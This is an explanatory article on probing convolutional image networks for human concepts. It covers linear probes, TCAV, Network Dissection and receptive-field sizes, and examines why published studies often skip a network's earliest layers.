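# Which layers of a convolutional network to probe for concepts, and why the earliest are often left out

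## What is a layer, and what does it mean to probe one?

A convolutional neural network recognises images by passing them through a series of computing steps, called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before, using weights set during training, and outputs new numbers. These outputs are the layer's activations for that image. Ordinary training adjusts the weights only to make the last layer's classifications more accurate, so any detection of stripes, wheels or fur in earlier layers is a by-product. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, try to find out whether the activations contain anything that people would recognise as a concept.

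*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of the field, counts as a concept any notion that natural language can describe and that an annotator can attach to an image or a patch of one. "Red" and "snake" both qualify. To look for a concept in a network, a researcher has to choose a layer. Many studies skip the early layers, close to the input, and many avoid the fully connected layers, close to the output. Both practices stem from how a convolutional network is built.

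### One image through VGG-16

VGG-16 is an old network whose very regular design makes it easy to follow. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), of Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, described it in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. It has sixteen layers with trainable weights, thirteen convolutional and three fully connected. It sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet competition, whose training set held 1.3 million images.

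The input is a colour image of 224×224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 150,528 numbers, from which it first subtracts the average colour of the training set. The first convolutional layer then applies 64 filters, each a block of 27 weights covering 3×3 pixels in three colours. The network places a filter over one spot of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds the products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. It repeats this at every pixel with the same weights, and a border of padding keeps the output at 224×224. The resulting grid, called a feature map, has high values wherever the image resembles the pattern in the filter. The 64 filters produce 64 feature maps, or channels. A single channel of a convolutional layer is also called a unit.

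Each filter in the second layer again covers 3×3 positions, but it spans all 64 channels of the first layer's output, so it has 576 weights and can respond to combinations of the features detected there. It also covers more of the image, because each of its inputs already depends on a small patch. The receptive field of a value in a feature map is the patch of the input image that can affect it, and it grows from layer to layer.

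After these two convolutions, the network shrinks the grid by max-pooling, which divides each feature map into 2×2 blocks and keeps only the largest value in each, halving the height and width. VGG-16 does this five times, reducing the grid from 224×224 to 7×7. Meanwhile, the number of channels grows from 64 to 512, so later layers represent more kinds of pattern at fewer positions.

The network then flattens the 7×7×512 values into a vector of 25,088 numbers and feeds it to a fully connected layer of 4,096 neurons. Each neuron has its own weight for each value, so this layer has about 103 million weights, roughly three quarters of the 138 million in the whole network. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that the layer can also run as a convolution with 7×7 filters. For an image of the standard size, each filter covers the whole final grid, so it has only one position and outputs a single number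 that isn't tied to any location in the image. A second fully connected layer of 4,096 neurons follows, then a third with 1,000, one for each class. The third layer's outputs are the class scores, or logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to one.

Researchers use short names for the layers, and VGG-16 code such as that on the course page *CNN Example Architectures* follows the same scheme. The convolutional layers form five blocks, conv1 to conv5, each ending in a pooling step, so conv3_3 is the third convolution of the third block and pool5 is the last pooling output. The fully connected layers continue the count as fc6, fc7 and fc8. In AlexNet, the 2012 network that made convolutional networks popular, fc6 is the sixth layer with weights, but in VGG-16 it is the fourteenth. The Stanford slides for *Lecture 9* by Li, Johnson and Yeung (2018) list rounded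 activation sizes for all of VGG-16. The table gives the unrounded sizes for the layers that matter most to probing.

| Layer | Grid × channels | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| input image | 224×224×3 | 150,528 |
| conv1_2 | 224×224×64 | 3,211,264 |
| conv2_2 | 112×112×128 | 1,605,632 |
| conv3_3 | 56×56×256 | 802,816 |
| conv4_3 | 28×28×512 | 401,408 |
| conv5_3 | 14×14×512 | 100,352 |
| pool5 | 7×7×512 | 25,088 |
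| fc6 | no grid | 4,096 |
| fc7 | no grid | 4,096 |
| fc8 (class scores) | no grid | 1,000 |

The first block inflates the image about 21-fold. From there the numbers fall, and fc7 has 784 times fewer values than conv1_2.

### How later networks differ

Much of the work on concepts uses residual networks, or ResNets, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They had found that simply stacking more layers made networks worse, even on the training images: a plain network of 34 layers had a higher training error than one of 18. Their remedy was the skip connection. A block of two or three convolutional layers computes some function F of its input x, and the network then adds the input back on:

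y = F(x) + x

The network does the addition channel by channel, and in the few places where the sizes differ, it first adjusts the input to match. With skip connections, the deeper network made fewer errors than the 18-layer version, with 25.03% of its top predictions wrong on ImageNet compared with 27.88%.

Residual connections make it less clear what counts as a "layer". One can read the activations inside a block or after the block's input is added back, and what earlier blocks produced is carried forward along with what later blocks add. Probes are usually applied to the block outputs, of which ResNet-50, the 50-layer version, has sixteen.

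ResNets also end differently, with no layer that corresponds to fc6. ResNet-50 reduces the image to a 7×7 grid with 2,048 channels, replaces each feature map by its mean, and uses one linear layer to turn the 2,048 means into class scores. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this averaging, called global average pooling, because large fully connected layers tend to overfit, which means they fit the training images too closely and do worse on new ones. In that paper's phrase, the averaging "sums out the spatial information". The penultimate layer, the last before the linear step that produces the class scores, is the vector of means in a ResNet and fc7 in VGG-16.

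GoogLeNet, the first of the Inception family, also lacks the large fully connected layers. It consists of modules that apply filters of several sizes in parallel and stack the resulting feature maps. Names such as mixed4a refer to these modules.

### Reading a concept from a layer

Probing begins with a finished network whose weights stay frozen. Suppose the concept is "striped". The researcher collects some photographs of striped things and some of other things, runs them all through the network, and records the activations at one layer. Those activations, with their labels, become the training data for a second and much smaller classifier, the probe. Usually it is linear: it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds everything up, and answers "striped" if

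w · f(x) + b > 0

where f(x) is the vector of activations for image x, w is the vector of the probe's weights and b is a constant. If the probe also sorts new images correctly, the concept is linearly readable at that layer. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) takes such success as evidence that the model has learned the concept, and this is how most of the field reads it.

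Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. A probe measures the network without changing it. Their probes predicted the classes that the network had learned to distinguish, but they noted that any other set of labels would work, so a probe can also be trained on labels for a concept.

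Why restrict the probe to a linear rule? Alain and Bengio's answer starts from information theory. A layer works only with what the layer before supplies, so information about the image can get lost on the way through the network but never increases. If Y is the activation of one layer, computed from the image X, and Z is that of a later layer, computed from Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Anything that a layer reveals about stripes was already there in the pixels. A probe of unlimited power could therefore do its best work on the raw image, and its success at some layer would tell us little about the network. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a picture of a lion and a printout of the same image file as rows of digits. The printout has at least as much information in it, but only the picture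 gets a person out of the way in time. A linear probe measures this kind of convenience. It can succeed only where the network has already brought the concept into a form that one weighted sum can pick up, and a weighted sum is also all that the network's own last layer has to work with.

The sizes in the table matter in practice because a linear probe on the flattened activations needs one weight for each value. That is 4,096 weights at fc7 and more than three million at conv1_2, while a typical concept set holds a few dozen or a few hundred images. With so many weights per image, a probe can separate its training images perfectly even when the labels are meaningless, so only accuracy on new images counts. Researchers have several ways to reduce the number of values before probing, as Alain and Bengio did for the larger layers.

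In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used the linear probe for another purpose, to find a direction that represents a concept. Each image is treated as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. The probe's decision boundary is a flat surface that separates the striped images from the others as well as possible. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing to the striped side. It is the probe's weights w, scaled to length one. Kim and colleagues take it to represent "striped" only in that layer. A CAV from conv5_3 can't be used at fc7, or the reverse, because the vector has 100,352 entries at conv5_3, once flattened, and 4,096 at fc7.

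With the CAV in hand, one can ask whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". Write v for the CAV, and h for everything the network does between the chosen layer and the zebra score. The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes, for one image x, is the rate at which the score changes when the activations move a little way along v:

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

A positive S(x) means that a small push towards "striped" would make the network more inclined to answer "zebra". The TCAV score (the T is for "testing") is the share of zebra images for which this holds:

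TCAV = |{x in X : S(x) > 0}| / |X|

where X is the set of zebra images. If the push raises the zebra score for 80 photographs out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.8. It makes no difference whether the push raised the score by a lot or by next to nothing, since only the sign counts. Kim and colleagues were aware of this and mention that one could use the size of the effect instead. *α-TCAV* (2026) treats the all-or-nothing count as a real weakness, because an image near the tipping point can flip from 0 to 1 with a slightly different CAV, and the score can then vary a good deal from one run to the next.

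A second problem is that any two sets of images give a CAV, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random images, and accept the concept only if the scores differ from 0.5 in a statistical test. A score of 0.5 is expected from a direction with no consistent relation to the class.

The other main approach labels single units instead of directions across a whole layer. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used it to label units with objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. The method marks where a unit's feature map has high values, enlarges that map to the size of the image, and assigns the unit a concept if the marked area overlaps well enough with the regions that annotators outlined for that concept (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023, *From Neural Activations to Concepts*).

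### Encoded, located, used

Looking for stripes in a network can mean any of three things, and they do not all require probing the same layer.

One question is whether the layer encodes the concept, meaning that a simple classifier can use its activations to tell striped images from others. A linear probe tests this directly and can be trained on any layer, whether or not the activations are arranged in an image grid.

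Another question is where in the image the concept appears. Answering it requires a layer that still has spatial positions. At conv5_3 in VGG-16, the grid has 14×14 positions, spaced 16 pixels apart in the input, so a researcher can point to the part of the grid that responds to the zebra's flank. This isn't possible at fc7, which has no grid. Location can also affect a probe's answer when the researcher isn't asking about it. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) built artificial images with striped shapes only on the left or only on the right, and showed that a CAV can represent "stripes on the left" when all the example images have stripes there.

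A probe cannot show whether the network uses the concept when it classifies an image. Probes detect correlations in the activations, not causes, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this among the main difficulties of the method. Lee and colleagues also warn that the network may not rely on the features that the probe found. For example, a probe might detect stripes perfectly at some layer even though the zebra score depends on the outline of the head.

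Kim and colleagues tested whether TCAV scores reflect the concepts a network uses to classify images. They added written captions to photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on them. The captions always matched the class in one training set and were less reliable in the others, so a network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. The researchers then removed the captions and checked whether accuracy dropped. All four networks had relied more on the picture for cabs, while some had relied on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" largely matched these results. This is decent evidence that the TCAV score can track which concepts a network uses, though the test involved only three classes and two concepts that are easy to tell apart. Concepts overlap in ordinary photographs, and Nicolson and colleagues caution that a vector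 labelled "striped" may also represent a related concept, in which case the score mixes the two.

The methods all begin with a choice of layer, and the choice affects the result. A probe's accuracy is "highly dependent" on the layer, according to *Concept Probing* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025). TCAV scores for one concept and one class also differ between layers of the same network, as *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found for "striped" and "zebra" in three networks. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) compared three layers of one network and found that CAVs varied less at every layer as the number of examples grew, but that they varied much more at some layers than at others for the same number of examples. Nicolson and colleagues note that testing every layer can take too much computation and that it is unclear which ones to pick. A claim that a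 network has the concept "striped", or that stripes matter to how it classifies zebras, is therefore a claim about the chosen layer, and a different layer might have led to a different claim.

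## Why do studies of concepts leave out the early layers?

Few published studies of concepts start at a network's first convolution. Some start a few layers later and others at the last convolutional layer, and researchers often explain the choice in a single sentence.

### Where researchers start

In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) examined only the final convolutional layer of four networks, except in the 152-layer ResNet, where they added the one before it. The networks, which included AlexNet and VGG-16, could already recognise ImageNet photographs, and the researchers trained them further to detect cancer in mammograms. They then asked two breast radiologists and a medical physicist what individual units responded to. They expected earlier layers to detect mostly gradients, or changes in brightness,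 and the final layer to contain the most high-level concepts, which seemed most likely to match the terms that radiologists use.

Many of its units did match features the experts recognised, such as masses with spiky edges and several kinds of calcification. But the experts also labelled one unit "fatty breast texture", which an earlier layer might represent just as well. The study didn't test this. Expert time was also limited. The annotations covered 134 units from all four networks, while the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 alone has 512.

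Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) give a more general version of the same reason in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*. They ignored the early layers on the grounds that these mostly recognise colour and texture, whereas their own concepts were of medium or high abstraction, such as composite shapes and parts of the human body. Yet the first layer they probed in ResNet-50 was still fairly early, in the second block of the first of the network's four stages (groups of blocks). The concepts they tested in that network were stripes, zigzags and dots, which other researchers class as textures, so researchers evidently differ on which concepts count as low-level.

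Kim and colleagues say their GoogLeNet results cover all layers, but the layer-by-layer charts in their appendix begin at mixed3a, the first Inception module, which comes after three convolutional layers. For Inception v3, a deeper successor, they used only the last three modules. They point out that a TCAV score measured close to the class scores reflects a more direct influence on the prediction, which is a reason to prefer late layers for any concept.

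Nicolson and colleagues reviewed studies that had used CAVs in medical imaging and computer vision. Their summary table lists eight, and they judged that six of these could have benefited from a check for differences between layers. Almost none of the papers they reviewed had tested for such problems, and those that did had trained CAVs in several layers. The table doesn't list the layers each study probed, so we can't tell from it how many of the eight skipped the early ones. When Nicolson and colleagues measured how well TCAV scores agree across the layers of ResNet-50, they used the eighth to the fifteenth block and nothing from the first two stages.

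The clearest exception is *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, which traces how the concepts in one layer contribute to those in the next. Its fullest version covers all thirteen convolutional layers of VGG-16. In the early layers, it found that yellow colour and oriented brown patterns contributed to the class "church". That version covered only ten classes, whereas a four-layer version starting at conv2_2 covered fifty. The paper lists the lack of a method for choosing layers among its limitations.

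Work from 2025 and 2026 is no more uniform. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, trained CAVs at the end of every stage of ResNet-50, including the first. In *GCAV*, which merges the CAVs from several layers into one, He and colleagues repeat the usual view that lower layers capture edges and textures, but doubt that a rule for picking layers in one network would carry over to another of a different depth. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) also avoided choosing a layer in advance. It compared the layers of a vision-language transformer, which is not a convolutional network, and found that most concept vectors worked best 78 to 90% of the way through.

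*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026), the most recent of these studies, left out the earliest layers even though nearly all the properties it tested were low-level. The researchers examined four networks trained on photographs of crops, weeds and flowers, and tested whether the activity of single units went along with measurable properties of small image patches. The low-level properties were edge statistics, colour histograms and several measures of texture. The researchers chose "mid", "mid-deep" and "deep" layers, which in VGG-16 were conv3_3, conv4_3 and conv5_3, because they wanted points spread along the network without near-duplicates. On new images, an average of 40.2% of the links between a unit and a property held up at the mid layers, compared with 12.0% at the deep ones. The rate was highest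 at the earliest depth they tested, and it may well be higher still in the layers they left out.

| Study | Network | Earliest layer examined | What comes before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | VGG-16 | conv5_3 | 12 of 13 convolutions |
| Kim and colleagues | Inception v3 | mixed_8 | 8 of 11 modules |
| Nicolson and colleagues | ResNet-50 | first block of stage 3 | 7 of 16 blocks |
| Dalal and colleagues | VGG-16 | conv3_3 | 6 of 13 convolutions |
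| Kim and colleagues | GoogLeNet | mixed3a | 3 convolutions |
| Schmalwasser and colleagues | ResNet-50 | last block of stage 1 | 2 of 16 blocks |
| Mikriukov and colleagues | ResNet-50 | second block of stage 1 | 1 of 16 blocks |
| *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* | VGG-16 | conv1_1 | nothing |

Researchers who justify leaving out the early layers mostly argue that those layers detect simple things, while the concepts of interest are complex. That is a sensible reason for a concept like "snake" but not for "red", and Kim and colleagues found that probes for colours did well at every depth they tested. Skipping early layers as a rule would need a justification that doesn't depend on the choice of concept.

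### How much of the image a unit covers

One candidate is the size of the receptive field, which follows from the design of the network. Let r be the width of the receptive field in pixels and j the distance, also in pixels, between neighbouring positions of the grid. For the input, both equal 1. A layer with filters k positions wide, which moves them s positions at a time, changes the two numbers as follows:

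r_new = r_old + (k − 1) × j_old

j_new = j_old × s

Each convolution in VGG-16 has k = 3 and s = 1, so conv1_1 has a receptive field of 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 pixels and conv1_2 has one of 5. Each max-pooling layer has k = 2 and s = 2. The first widens the receptive field to 6 pixels and doubles the spacing to 2, so each convolution in the second block adds 4 pixels instead of 2. Later pooling layers double the spacing again, so each convolution adds 8 pixels in the third block, 16 in the fourth and 32 in the fifth. The table lists the receptive field of the last convolution in each block.

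| Layer | Receptive field (pixels) | Spacing (pixels) | Share of a 224×224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_2 | 5×5 | 1 | 0.05% |
| conv2_2 | 14×14 | 2 | 0.4% |
| conv3_3 | 40×40 | 4 | 3% |
| conv4_3 | 92×92 | 8 | 17% |
| conv5_3 | 196×196 | 16 | 77% |

The supplement to *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* lists smaller widths for the last four of these layers (10, 32, 80 and 176 pixels) than the formula gives for a standard VGG-16, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

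Units in the earliest layers receive input from patches too small to show concepts such as stripes or a wheel. If a zebra's stripes are 10 pixels wide, the 5×5 patch that feeds a unit in VGG-16's conv1_2 contains only black, only white or a single boundary, which could just as well belong to a table. A patch must span two or three stripes, or 20 to 30 pixels, to show the pattern repeating, and VGG-16's receptive fields reach that width in the third block. A wheel 120 pixels across doesn't fit into a receptive field until conv5_1, where the width is 132 pixels. The effective widths are smaller still, because pixels near the edge of a receptive field have less influence on the unit. In conv1_2, nine paths of weights lead from the central pixel of the patch to the unit's value, but only one leads from each corner.

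This argument is strong for methods that label single units. No unit in conv1_2 can detect wheels of that size, regardless of training, so a researcher looking for a wheel unit can skip the first block without missing one.

The argument that early units see only small patches of the image is much weaker against probes. A probe on the flattened activations of conv1_2 has weights for every position, so its output depends on the entire image. The output of a probe on averaged feature maps does too. If such a probe fails to detect wheels, the cause must be how a linear probe combines evidence from the small patches, not that part of the wheel was out of range.

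The size of the details a layer responds to also depends on the scale of the picture. Dalal and colleagues cut patches of 20×20 pixels out of their photographs and enlarged them to the input size of each network, which for VGG-16 is a factor of about eleven. A unit in conv3_3 covers 40 pixels of the enlarged patch, or fewer than 4 pixels of the original photograph. Their "mid" layer therefore responded to smaller details of a leaf than conv1_2 would have in the full-sized photograph. "Skip the first two blocks" can't be a general rule, because enlarging the image changes which details those blocks cover.

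### The information is there, but can a linear probe use it?

The rule that information about the image never increases from layer to layer also holds for information about a concept. With C for the label ("striped" or not), and X, Y and Z again for the image, an earlier layer and a later one,

I(C; Z) ≤ I(C; Y) ≤ I(C; X)

This can also be shown without information theory. If a classifier recognises stripes from conv5_3, putting the layers between conv1_2 and conv5_3 in front of it produces a classifier that works on conv1_2 and gives exactly the same answers. So with no limit on the type of classifier, the best achievable accuracy at conv1_2 is at least as high as at conv5_3.

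In a ResNet, this applies only to the outputs of whole blocks, because the skip connection may give a later layer information that the activations inside a block lack.

So the early layers do contain the concept, and if a probe can't find it there, the reason must be a limit of the probe. An example with four tiny images shows how this can happen. The layer in this example has only two positions and two channels. One channel detects vertical edges, with values v1 and v2 at the two positions, and the other detects horizontal edges, with values h1 and h2. Each value is 1 if the edge is there and 0 if not. The concept is "a vertical and a horizontal edge at the same place", as in a cross or a corner.

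| Image | v1 | v2 | h1 | h2 | Concept present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The four numbers settle the question completely, and anyone can read the answer off the table. A linear probe can't. Suppose one existed, with weights w and constant b. It would have to give a positive result for A and for B, so the sum of the two results would also be positive. Adding the activations of A and B gives (1, 1, 1, 1), hence

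w · (1, 1, 1, 1) + 2b > 0

For C and D the probe would have to give results of zero or less. But their activations also add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), hence

w · (1, 1, 1, 1) + 2b ≤ 0

Both can't be true, so no such probe exists, whatever the weights and however many copies of these images the researcher collects.

One more layer solves the problem. A single filter, applied at both positions, can compute

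c = max(0, v + h − 1)

which is 1 where both edges are present and 0 everywhere else. Images A and B now each have a 1 at one of the two positions, while C and D have only zeros. The probe "c1 + c2 − 0.5 > 0" classifies all four correctly. The new layer contains less information than the old one, since C and D have become indistinguishable, and yet the concept has become linearly readable.

In this example, a linear probe on the first layer can still classify three of the four images correctly by adding v2 and h1 and subtracting 0.5. Its accuracy would be 75%, well above chance, even though no linear probe on that layer can represent the concept. Averaging each feature map before probing, as many researchers do to reduce the number of weights in the probe, makes the problem worse. All four images then have the same averages, one half for vertical edges and one half for horizontal ones, so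 no classifier, linear or not, could tell them apart. The inequality above doesn't rule this out, because the next layer works from the full feature maps and not from their averages. Averaged activations from an early layer can therefore hold less information about a concept than averaged activations from a later one.

Probing is easier in real layers than in these four images, because the receptive fields overlap, the values are graded, and photographs of a concept usually differ from other photographs in several simple ways at once. If most of the snakes in a concept set lie in grass, a probe on conv1_2 can do quite well by measuring the amount of green. A probe that succeeds on an early layer may therefore be detecting something simpler than the complex concept it was trained on, and the proof shows that failure on an early layer is inconclusive too.

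The argument is weak for simple concepts, because they don't require combining simpler features. Redness, for example, is already close to a weighted sum of colour values. The measurements broadly fit this. Kim and colleagues found that probes for objects improved with depth, and Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the early and middle layers of ResNet-50 were more likely than late ones to learn textures. Readability is probably the best reason to skip early layers, but it applies only to concepts that depend on how simpler features are arranged.

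### Early filters are much alike in every network

Another worry is that the early layers reveal nothing specific to the network under study. In networks trained on photographs, the first-layer filters nearly always become edge detectors and patches of colour, whatever classes the networks are trained to recognise.

The standard evidence is an experiment by Yosinski, Clune, Bengio and Lipson in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They randomly divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two sets of 500, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each set. For each n from 1 to 7, they copied the first n layers of one network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from scratch on the other network's classes. If the copied layers are general, the new network should be about as accurate as one trained entirely on those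 classes.

Accuracy held up when Yosinski and colleagues copied one or two layers from a network trained on different classes. It fell slightly with three copied layers and further with four or more. Part of the drop was unrelated to the change of classes. In a control, they copied layers from a network trained on the same 500 classes, and accuracy still fell when they cut that network in the middle, apparently because neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during training and the retrained layers could not restore the fit. They concluded that this effect caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, while features specific to the original classes caused most of it at layers 6 and 7.

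These results support the view that the first two layers of such a network are largely interchangeable between tasks of this kind. However, the two tasks used random halves of one collection of photographs, and the networks were from AlexNet's generation. The mammogram networks of Wu and colleagues are a more extreme case. They started with weights from ImageNet, and later training probably changed their first layers only a little, though the study did not test this. If that is right, labels for those layers would have described photographs of dogs and cars as much as breast tissue.

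A feature that all networks share can't be ignored if the aim is to explain a decision. An edge detector or a detector of red may be the same in many networks and still affect how one of them recognises fire engines, and Kim and colleagues found the concept "red" important for that class. Two networks with identical early layers yield the same CAV in those layers if the researcher uses the same images and fits the probe in the same way. But if their later layers learned to distinguish different classes, a step towards "red" can raise a score in one network and not in the other.

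The generality of early-layer features is a good reason to skip those layers for some questions but not others. A researcher studying what a mammogram network has learned that an ImageNet network has not will probably find little in the first two layers. Those layers are worth including, however, when the question is whether a skin-cancer classifier relies on skin colour.

### Too many numbers for too few images

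The last argument is that a probe with enough weights can fit even meaningless labels. A set of n points can be separated under every possible labelling if the space has at least n − 1 dimensions and the points are in general position, meaning that no point lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface that the others span. The activations of different photographs are nearly always in general position when there are enough dimensions.

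The proof takes a few lines. Give each image i a label y_i of +1 or −1, in any way at all, and ask for a probe that reproduces the labels exactly:

w · f(x_i) + b = y_i for i = 1, …, n

This is a system of n linear equations with d + 1 unknowns, which are the d weights in w (one for each dimension) and the constant b. For points in general position the equations are independent, so a solution exists whenever there are at least n unknowns, which means d ≥ n − 1.

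A probe can separate 100 images perfectly, even if their labels were assigned by coin toss, when a layer has at least 99 dimensions. In VGG-16, conv1_2 has 3,211,264. But fc7, the usual example of a compact layer, has 4,096, about 41 times as many as needed, and perfect separation is guaranteed there for up to about 4,000 images. Perfect accuracy on the 100 training images is therefore not evidence that either layer represents the concept. High dimensionality is a valid objection to relying on training accuracy, but it applies to every layer of VGG-16 that people commonly probe, so it gives no reason to leave out only the early ones.

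Averaging each feature map even reverses the order. Conv1_2 then has 64 values and conv5_3 has 512, and in ResNet-50 the end of the first stage has 256 compared with 2,048 at the end of the last. A probe now has the least freedom in the early layer. With 64 dimensions and 100 images, a linear probe is no longer guaranteed to separate every labelling, although it can still separate about 99.9% of them, according to a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. With 200 images, the share is less than one in a million. Averaging also discards all spatial arrangement, as with the four images above.

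High dimension also leaves the direction of the CAV poorly determined, because many different probes fit the same images equally well. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained CAVs on 60 images of a concept and 60 random ones. In ResNet-50, the layers they used had 341,197 dimensions on average. They kept the concept images the same, changed the random ones, and compared the resulting CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was only 0.40 for the usual type of linear probe, a support vector machine.

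Their own method skips the fitting. It subtracts the average activation of all the images from that of the concept images and uses the difference as the CAV. The similarity rose to 0.82, and the accuracy was 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the usual probe. Since the layers were the same, dimension can't be the only cause of the instability; the fitting procedure, which involved chance, must have contributed. These figures are averages over several layers, so they don't show that the early ones were worse. Mikriukov and colleagues, who did compare depths, recommend averaged feature maps as the default because the CAVs vary less from run to run, including in early layers.

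A layer's size directly affects how much memory and computing time it needs. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the activations for one image take about 13 megabytes at conv1_2 and 16 kilobytes at fc7. Schmalwasser and colleagues needed an average of 135 seconds to compute one CAV for ResNet-50 with the usual method. At that rate, the 500 training runs typical of a TCAV test would take almost 19 hours for one concept in one layer, and the early layers would take longer than average because they are the largest. Their own method needs 1.1 seconds per CAV, or about nine minutes for 500. That speed let them train CAVs for a set of textures in all four stages of ResNet-50, including the first, and repeat the work after every pass through the training data.

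## What do units respond to at each depth?

Most of the reasons for leaving out the early layers assume that those layers detect only edges and colours. Researchers can check this without training a probe, either by looking at the images that activate a unit most strongly or by searching a layer's activations for patterns that recur across many images. Studies of both kinds found that colours and textures dominate the early layers and that objects become common in later ones. But they also found early units that detect much more than edges, and late units that poorly detect the objects they seem to represent.

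### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), Zeiler and Fergus examined a slightly altered AlexNet with five convolutional layers. They ran ImageNet's validation photographs through it and selected the nine strongest activations of each feature map they displayed. To see what had caused an activation, they set all other values in the layer to zero and ran the network's steps in reverse. Max-pooling has no exact inverse, so they recorded where each block's maximum had been and put the value back there. They then set negative values to zero, applied the layer's own filters in flipped form, and repeated this for each earlier layer down to the pixels. The result looks like a small piece of the photograph showing only the structures that contributed to the activation.

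The second layer responded to corners and to edges combined with colours. The third responded to textures, such as mesh, and to printed text. The fourth was more specific to certain classes, with maps for dog faces and birds' legs. The fifth responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in many different poses, though there were exceptions. The nine image patches for one fifth-layer map seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstruction showed that the map was responding to the grass in the background.

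Zeiler and Fergus tested their reconstructions by sliding a grey square over the photographs. When the square covered the structure shown in the reconstruction, the feature map's activity dropped sharply, which is good evidence that the method finds what drives a map's strongest responses. The evidence about whole layers is weaker, because they displayed a random selection of maps without counting how many in each layer responded to each kind of pattern, and a map's nine strongest activations reveal little about the thousands of weaker ones.

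Inspecting the early layers helped Zeiler and Fergus improve AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse detail but little in between, and its second layer showed artefacts because the first moved its filters four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus made the first-layer filters smaller and moved them two pixels at a time. The share of validation photographs whose correct class was missing from the network's top five predictions then fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

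### Matching units to labelled regions

Judging units by eye is slow, and VGG-16 has 4,224 of them in its convolutional layers alone. Network Dissection automates the work by comparing each unit with Broden, an image collection that Bau and colleagues assembled from several older ones. Broden has 1,197 labels, including 11 colours, 47 textures and 584 objects. Most come with outlines that show which pixels they apply to, while texture and scene labels cover the whole image. For one unit, the procedure is as follows:

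1. Run all the Broden images through the network, collect the unit's values at every position of every feature map, and find the threshold T that only 0.5% of them exceed.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the annotated image by interpolating between neighbouring positions.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T. Call the marked area M and the area that carries the label for some concept L.
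4. Measure the overlap of the two areas across all images that have labels of the same category (colours, say, or objects):

   IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

5. Count the unit as a detector for the concept if this "intersection over union" is above 0.04. If several concepts qualify, keep the one with the highest value.

The IoU is 1 when the areas coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels and lamps cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough for the unit to count as a lamp detector. The cut-off is still well above chance, since a randomly placed area covering 0.5% of the pixels would score below 0.005. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

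The same cut-off is strict for colours, however. A unit marks about 0.5% of all pixels, so even if every marked pixel has the right colour, its IoU can't exceed 0.005/p, where p is the share of pixels with that colour. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so the average share is about 9%, and the highest possible IoU for a colour with that share is about 0.055. If a colour covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, even a unit that responds to nothing else will fall below the cut-off. Network Dissection can therefore miss good detectors of common colours, and most colour units are in the early layers.

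Bau and colleagues compared the automatic labels with human judgement on an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and forests. Three people had written short descriptions of each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most. Other raters judged whether the descriptions were valid, and units with a valid description counted as interpretable. For each of these units, raters then looked at 15 images with highlighted patches and said whether a phrase described most of the patches, without knowing whether it was the human description or the automatic label. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also sorted the interpretable units by kind in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study.

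| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable units | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| – colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| – texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| – material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| – part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
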